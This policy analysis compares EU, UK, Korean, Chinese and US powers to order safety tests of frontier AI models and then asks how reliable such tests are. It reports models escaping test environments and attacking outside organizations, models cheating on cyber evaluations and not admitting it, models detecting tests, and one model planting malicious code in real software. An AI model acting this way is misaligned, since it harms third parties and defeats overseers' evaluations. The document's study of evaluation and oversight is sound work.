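The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It must check their information security and consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have had such contracts. That is sensible, because the organizations with the most experience of testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them.

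The Commission can choose experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A developer may object to an expert's independence or qualifications, but the regulation doesn't say that an objection suspends the evaluation.

The regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can do this before it opens formal proceedings, but it needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a violation. Lutnick made no such finding about Anthropic in his June letter.

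This stop order may be open to challenge. Article 101 lets the Commission adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for cases that may end in a fine, and a developer could argue that a power to block a model before a case begins is neither. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply, and let it see the evidence. None of these requirements applies to an access decision, and the Commission doesn't have to open formal proceedings before it asks to test a model.

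### The first requests

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls informal technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if those talks are not sufficient.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the date as August 29. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

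One set of requests covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models already on the market. In the other, companies that had not published summaries of their training data were asked to provide them and to explain how they comply with copyright law. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone, whereas Borak and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) give it as the total for both sets. The number of developers that had to answer questions about safety testing could therefore be much smaller than 30.

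Under the wording of Articles 91 and 101 of the AI Act, the August requests were binding, even though each was titled "Simple request for information". Article 91, which covers the models underlying AI systems, provides that the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. In EU competition law, by contrast, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and only a formal decision compels it to answer. Mondaq explains that the AI Act now makes the same distinction for certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, but Article 91 does not make it for models.

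### Models that escaped their tests

The AI Office gained its powers just after several developers had lost control of models during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its Claude models had attacked three organizations during cybersecurity tests. In September, Google reported that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

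Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July incidents before they became public. But the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code.

In October, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about the incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On November 6 it sent them more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents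 were doing. A request for information is of little use when the company does not know what its agents did.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

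### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described a narrower scope, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market.

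Others doubt the Act goes even that far. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Act contains exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around them by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

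The official's view would be enough for a case about the Hugging Face attack, but it would not help the Commission test a dangerous model while it is still contained in the developer's own systems, which is when a test could prevent the most harm. The threat to remove a model from the market also has no force if the model was never on it. US officials, by contrast, see models before release under their voluntary agreements.

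### No Commission evaluation so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. Its spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg suggests that it had not begun evaluating OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has tested frontier models by agreement. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Article 55 puts duties on developers but gives regulators no right to examine a model, although Clubic presents the testing as an early use of that article.

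Voluntary access depends heavily on the developer and the US government, as ENISA's experience shows. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch. Anthropic agreed in principle in June to provide access to Mythos 5, but ENISA did not get it until five months after the company's first announcement in April. The US export restrictions in June contributed to the delay, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that the same problem could recur.

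A binding decision ordering access might not work if US export law barred Anthropic from giving foreigners a model, because the company would have to break either American or European law. Article 101 also allows fines only for intentional or negligent conduct, and Anthropic could argue that its refusal was neither.

### Staff and political will

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while The New Indian Express put the office's total staff at about 125. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

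A few dozen people could probably evaluate one or two models in depth, especially with outside experts, but they could not retest every major release from every developer. This limit matters more in Europe than it would under a system of test orders, because the Commission has to do the testing itself. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on model testing and other matters.

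The Commission may also hesitate to use its powers. Most of the developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. The EU official quoted in The New Indian Express admitted that the bloc might be reluctant to use its full powers against them because Europe depends on American technology.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

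The UK has relied on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute, which helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, began in 2023 without any legal power to demand a model. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it published no bill in the following year. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom, the communications regulator, a narrower power to require an online service to carry out a specified test or demonstration while Ofcom staff watch remotely. As passed, the Act covers social media and search services, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of such a service or works like one.

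South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. As in Article 55, the developer chooses the tests. The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to correct them. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

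China comes closest to prescribing a test. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard issued in February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. China imposes these requirements through general rules and registration, not through orders to named companies. The questions mostly concern forbidden content, such as political material and discrimination, so a model that can break into a computer network could still pass.

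## What state laws and bills in Congress add

State frontier AI laws mostly require a developer to write its own testing plan and follow it. None lets an official choose a test and make a developer run it. Congress has not given any federal agency that power either, although one House bill would come close to doing so. Federal proposals differ on who should choose the tests and who should run them.

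### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and tests, and must publish a summary of the results when it releases a new model. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

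California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and a developer commits one if it fails to follow its own framework. The state could fine a developer that promised to try every new model against a set of practice networks and then skipped the test, but not one that never promised it. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a bargain. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The government's checks are the weaker part of the bargain, because SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model itself. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

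OpenAI backed four more California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and protections for children who use chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them on September 8, 2026, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rules on evaluators and auditors could make outside checks more credible, but they would not by themselves let an official pick the test.

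New York's legislature originally passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A state official could have used that ban to demand evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports and must report serious safety incidents, according to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days in most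 cases.

Illinois's SB 315, whose duties begin in January 2027, goes further by requiring outside audits. An auditor can catch a developer that skipped a test in its own plan, which a state official reading a published summary might miss. But auditing whether a developer followed its plan doesn't produce new evidence about the model. If the plan contains a weak hacking test, the developer can pass the audit by running that test as planned.

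*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a test into a statute, but a weaker one against letting an official order a test, since the official could choose a different one for the next model.

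A state attorney general could still require a particular test through a settlement, as the FTC did with Rite Aid. But the attorney general would first need a violation to allege, and a developer that follows a vague plan may not commit one.

### How the FRONTIER Act would choose a test

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its strictest requirements apply to "very large" developers, those that over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

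A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private firm with a federal licence, to judge whether it keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the choice of test would pass through several hands:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes a rule setting minimum requirements for assessments.
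2. A firm that wants a licence submits a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.
3. The Under Secretary grants the licence after finding that every element of the plan is adequate.
4. The developer chooses one of the licensed firms.
5. The firm assesses the developer and reports to it and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

The government would approve a verifier's methods in advance but would not choose the test for a particular model. Developers could also choose the most lenient verifier. The bill partly guards against this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

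Section 5(h) of the FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a test order in the published texts. The Under Secretary may at any time require a very large developer to obtain an "ad hoc assessment", or require a verifier to prepare one. The Under Secretary must consider the assessment necessary to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer has made recommended corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a serious incident. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to $1 million a day.

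If a very large developer's model escaped from its test environment and broke into another company's servers, the Under Secretary could order an assessment the next morning, without publishing a draft, taking comments or finding that the model is dangerous. The bill requires nothing like EPA's statement of need. The verifier would have a right of access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records.

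However, the bill does not clearly let the Under Secretary tell the verifier which test to run. It defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. A verifier could meet that definition by running the model against fifty practice networks or mostly by reading the developer's files. If the verifier's approved plan had no good test for escapes, the Under Secretary could revoke the verifier's licence for using obsolete methods or change the minimum requirements by rule, but neither would produce a test that week. Adding a sentence to section 5(h) that let the Under Secretary specify the method would allow the Under Secretary to order a particular test.

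The power would also take time to become usable. Nobody could order an assessment until the Under Secretary had licensed a verifier, and licensing depends on a rule that must go through notice and comment. The bill sets the same 180-day deadline for that rule and two others, on frameworks and on what counts as a significant modification. But none of the 16 rules GAO studied in 2009 took less than about a year. The Under Secretary would also start without an established office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions.

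### Stop orders that could lead to a test

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too close to allow time for it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

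Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria. The Secretary could therefore indirectly require a named test by making a particular result on it a condition for restoring the model. Lutnick gave Anthropic no such condition in June 2026.

The Secretary can use this route only in emergencies, after making at least a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. For help with a cyber weapon, the bill counts only assistance "that is not publicly available", so Anthropic would have had a strong defence if it was right that many public models could do what the Fable 5 jailbreak did. A regulator could not use this power to order a test just to find out whether a model is dangerous.

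The bill would also make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out the approach Lutnick used, though Commerce might still try to use export law by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign army.

Developers could request a hearing inside the Commerce Department and would get a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Apart from constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, and then only the federal courts in Washington could hear the case. A provisional order could therefore end without a judge ruling on it, as Lutnick's 18-day restriction did. Violating an order would carry fines of up to $10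 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### What Trahan changed in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. She released a summary of the new version on November 19 but had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

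The revision adds corrective orders, which could matter a great deal for testing, depending on their wording. An order to correct a failed safeguard might require the developer to prove that the repair worked, or only to make the repair. The EU's AI Act has the same ambiguity in its provision on measures to reduce a risk.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

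The July bill's biggest change is that it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The ban would probably also block a state from creating its own test orders, since the developer would have to disclose the results to the state. Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so a state could still go further.

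### The other federal proposals

The table compares the FRONTIER Act with four proposals whose terms are less settled. Two of them come from AI companies.

| Proposal | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Speed | Remedy | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The verifier, under a plan the government approved | The verifier | At least every six months, or on demand | Fines of up to $1 million a day; separate stop orders | Can review a stop order once it is final |
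| Senate talks | Undecided | In dispute | Before release | A block on release | Developer can challenge the block |
| Cantwell framework | Federal standards would guide the choice | Government and outside groups | "Continuous" | Undecided, perhaps civil or criminal penalties | Undecided |
| OpenAI's proposal | Common national protocols | Partly independent assessors | Before deployment | No deployment without an evaluation | Left open |
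| Anthropic's draft bill | Mainly the developer | The developer, with outside evaluators reviewing | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | A halt to the model | Only a judge can order the halt |

The Senate talks involved Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges". Both senators said the talks were at a standstill by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan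 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October. They call for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set standards for frontier models, and for the government and outside groups to then test the models continuously. A committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested dividing the testing by subject. Testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security experts, while an outside group might be well placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. That split is sensible because the weapons tests involve secrets that a private firm shouldn't hold. Cantwell's principles are not yet a bill, and nobody could enforce them until NIST had written the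 standards.

Other senators have proposed more direct government testing. Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a process led by NIST to test and verify models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A separate Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to a model 45 days before release; the maximum in President Trump's voluntary framework is 30 days. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before deploying it. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, warns that the bill could lead to nationalization.

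Access 45 days before release would give officials time to run short tests and act on the results. But like the European Commission's access power, it would leave the testing to the government.

### What the companies want

OpenAI asked Congress on September 9 to make testing mandatory. The requirements it proposed include common protocols for testing and independent assessment, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and "alignment-evaluation gates" that a model would have to go through before deployment. These gates would mostly involve propensity tests, such as tests of whether a model deceives its users. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI could easily afford demanding tests that a smaller rival might not be able to.

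Common protocols would let officials compare one developer's results with another's, which they can't do under the White House accord of September 2026. Officials would still need Congress to give them the power to demand an extra test when something unexpected happened.

Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress in the autumn. Under the bill, developers would test their own models for serious risks, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

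Under the draft, Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. These limits would have protected Anthropic from the letter it received in June, so the company has an obvious interest in them. Going to court needn't be slow, since a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so in an emergency. But the government would need evidence, and the draft, as Baker Botts describes it, doesn't let Commerce order the test that would provide it.

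### The case for and against a power to order tests

Supporters of private verification say it can keep up with the technology. In June, arguing for an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, Lori Trahan's office (2026) called private organizations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That is probably true if the regulator has to write a rule each time it changes a test, but less obviously so if it can issue orders. The better argument is that private verifiers may find it easier to hire people who know how to test frontier models.

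Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the government should do most of the checking at first. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), federal examiners would review developers and could direct accredited private firms to examine them further when there was cause. In the final phase, the government would assign a verifier for each type of risk, so a developer couldn't pick the most lenient firm. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that private firms could gradually take over routine checks but could never replace the government's authority to act when they fail.

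The 2026 incidents support ARI on this point. Several developers discovered only afterwards that their models had attacked other organizations during tests. A verifier whose next report was five months away might not have looked again unless someone had required it to.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued in May that mandatory government vetting would do little for security and would damage innovation and competition in a sector that was supporting much of the US economy. Lyons was criticizing a reported plan to require government approval for every new model, which would delay harmless releases along with dangerous ones. An order to test one model for a stated reason would do much less damage, but Lyons's objection would apply in full if an agency issued such orders for every release.

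President Trump holds that existing powers are enough. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the legislative framework his administration published in March 2026 opposes a new federal body to write AI rules and relies on existing regulators and industry-led standards. His view gained some support in June, when Commerce used existing export law to stop two models within hours. But Commerce had to stretch that law to do so, and nothing in it lets the department order a developer to run a test.

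Industry groups care at least as much about ending the differences among state laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework like Cantwell's would help only if it replaced those laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue, but the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. California, New York and Illinois take such similar approaches to frontier models that complying with all three is probably a modest expense for a company of OpenAI's size. Still, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that small differences in definitions and scope have held up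 legislation before.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, and will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, so her plan for federal testing has better prospects than when she published it.

Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects only light regulation to survive. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Even without a veto, a Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

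Some Republicans want legislation. Obernolte wrote much of the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and a Republican is one of the three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety. In September, Obernolte told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was still revising the bill. To pass before January, any version needs support from the current Republican majorities, and her change on state laws gives many Republicans less reason to vote for it.

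States could act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Until Congress overrides state AI laws, California or another state could amend its frontier AI law to let an official order a specific safety test.

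## Deciding whether an AI test is settled enough to order

A power to order tests is useful only if the agency has a test worth ordering. EPA's endocrine programme spent most of a decade validating methods before it could issue its first orders, and few AI tests have gone through anything similar. An agency can still judge a particular test by asking five questions:

1. Does it measure the hazard that worries the agency?
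2. Would two competent teams get the same result?
3. How much does the score depend on elicitation?
4. Does the model behave differently when it suspects a test?
5. Would any score change what the agency does?

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its best-known cyber test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

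### Whether the test measures the hazard

That assessment shows how two reasonable tests of "cyber capability" can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model has to turn 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. An official who had ordered only ExploitBench would not have learned that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network.

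A model can also score well without having the skill a test measures. AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, probed the evaluation software, attacked systems unrelated to the task or guessed. When AISI asked them afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time.

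AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because it may have missed some. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, so an agency can't correct for cheating by lowering the strongest models' scores. It would need the full transcripts and someone to check them.

Test scores also depend on how developers count refusals. Martino Lena notes that when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model was able to do what it declined to do. That choice is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures, and an official comparing the two scores would be misled.

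### Whether two teams would get the same result

No public study seems to have compared a frontier AI test's results across laboratories the way EPA did for its endocrine tests. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly, so they produced one set of results rather than two to compare.

The nearest thing is AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes a study by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each used its own private hacking tasks, and both found that recent models succeed more often when given more computing power. That agreement is encouraging, but because their tasks differed, neither could check the other's scores.

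Even a single team gets different results from one attempt to the next. When AISI first ran The Last Ones on Claude Mythos Preview, the model finished it in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the same model finished in six of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). With so few attempts, the two versions could be equally good. Three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and six with a rate between 26% and 88%.

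More attempts would solve this, and they are affordable. About 100 attempts would be enough to estimate a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in Zero Energy, a harder network exercise whose results AISI published in December 2026. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $17,000, less than a tenth of the American Chemistry Council's figure for a single bird-breeding study.

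Repeating a test doesn't reveal a mistake in its set-up. The Zero Energy exercise had a wrongly configured router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Every run had this error, which AISI disclosed. A second team building the exercise from a written specification might have got a different result and found out why.

### How much elicitation moves the score

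In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks to see how scores change with the token budget, which caps how many tokens (fragments of text, often short words) a model can read and write in one attempt. They used budgets far above the usual ones, let models submit repeated answers, and summarized a model's earlier work when it grew too long for the model to process at once.

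The effect of a larger token budget varied widely between tests. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Cyber tests were among the most sensitive to the budget. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, and on a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million.

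A model's score also depends on whether it gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 25 points when the software indicated whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it didn't. This feedback is realistic in a hacking test, since a real attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but not in a test about growing a virus, since someone asking a model how to do that can't see whether its answers are right.

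AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate on cyber tasks. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 points. If the pattern held, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

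An order can require a model's scores at several stated budgets, which is close to what McFadyen and colleagues recommend. It shouldn't require the model's "maximum" capability, because the score may still be rising even at the largest budget the developer can afford. In AISI's study, attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests also reporting the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. An official could use that figure to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal.

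### Whether the model recognizes the test

An AI model can often detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it otherwise would. EPA doesn't face this problem when it orders tests on a pigment, because being tested doesn't change how the pigment dissolves.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), examines whether monitors can still catch AI agents that misbehave. It concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

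The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test, but it leaves very few trials for comparison in which the model voiced no suspicion. If an agency ran 500 trials and kept only those in which the model never raised the possibility of a test, it would have about 20 left. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, it could still be misbehaving in up to 14% of such cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down.

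Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend.

A bad result is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved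 similarly.

The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation isn't real. That seems right, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do damage. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

Capability tests are less affected when a model detects that it is being tested. Testers are trying to get the model's best performance, so detection matters only if the model deliberately underperforms.

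### Whether any score implies a decision

Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole test at least once but not in most attempts, so whether it is flagged depends on whether the rule looks for a single success or success in most attempts. AISI and CAISI published the results without setting a pass mark.

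Which rule is better depends on the attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once. However, the exercise has no penalty for setting off alarms, and in a well-run company nine failed attempts would probably lead someone to investigate.

The same score can also justify different decisions about different models. Four publicly released models had already completed The Last Ones when Kimi K3 did, so Kimi K3 gave attackers little new capability. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, after which nobody could withdraw it or ensure its safeguards stayed in place.

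Some decisions don't need a pass mark, and a test may be good enough to support a warning before it is good enough to support a ban. After the Zero Energy results, for example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and to patch flaws within hours instead of days.

### Four kinds of test, from most to least ready

The table ranks the tests by how much an agency could rely on the result if it ordered one now.

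| Test | What a bad result would show | What a good result would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | The model can carry out this kind of attack | The model failed with this much computing and these tools | New models quickly outgrow the test |
| Safeguards | This way past the protections works | This much effort did not find a way past them | The result depends on the testers' skill |
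| Biological misuse | The model knows things that would help, or helps novices in a laboratory | The model lacks that knowledge, or gives little practical help | The quick tests are only loosely related to the hazard |
| Propensity | The model misbehaves in at least some situations | Very little, if the model suspected a test | The model may behave differently outside the test |

### Cyber capability

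Cyber tests come first because software can check the outcome and the tests are cheap to repeat. In Zero Energy, for example, the model had to recover an administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), so the result was either pass or fail.

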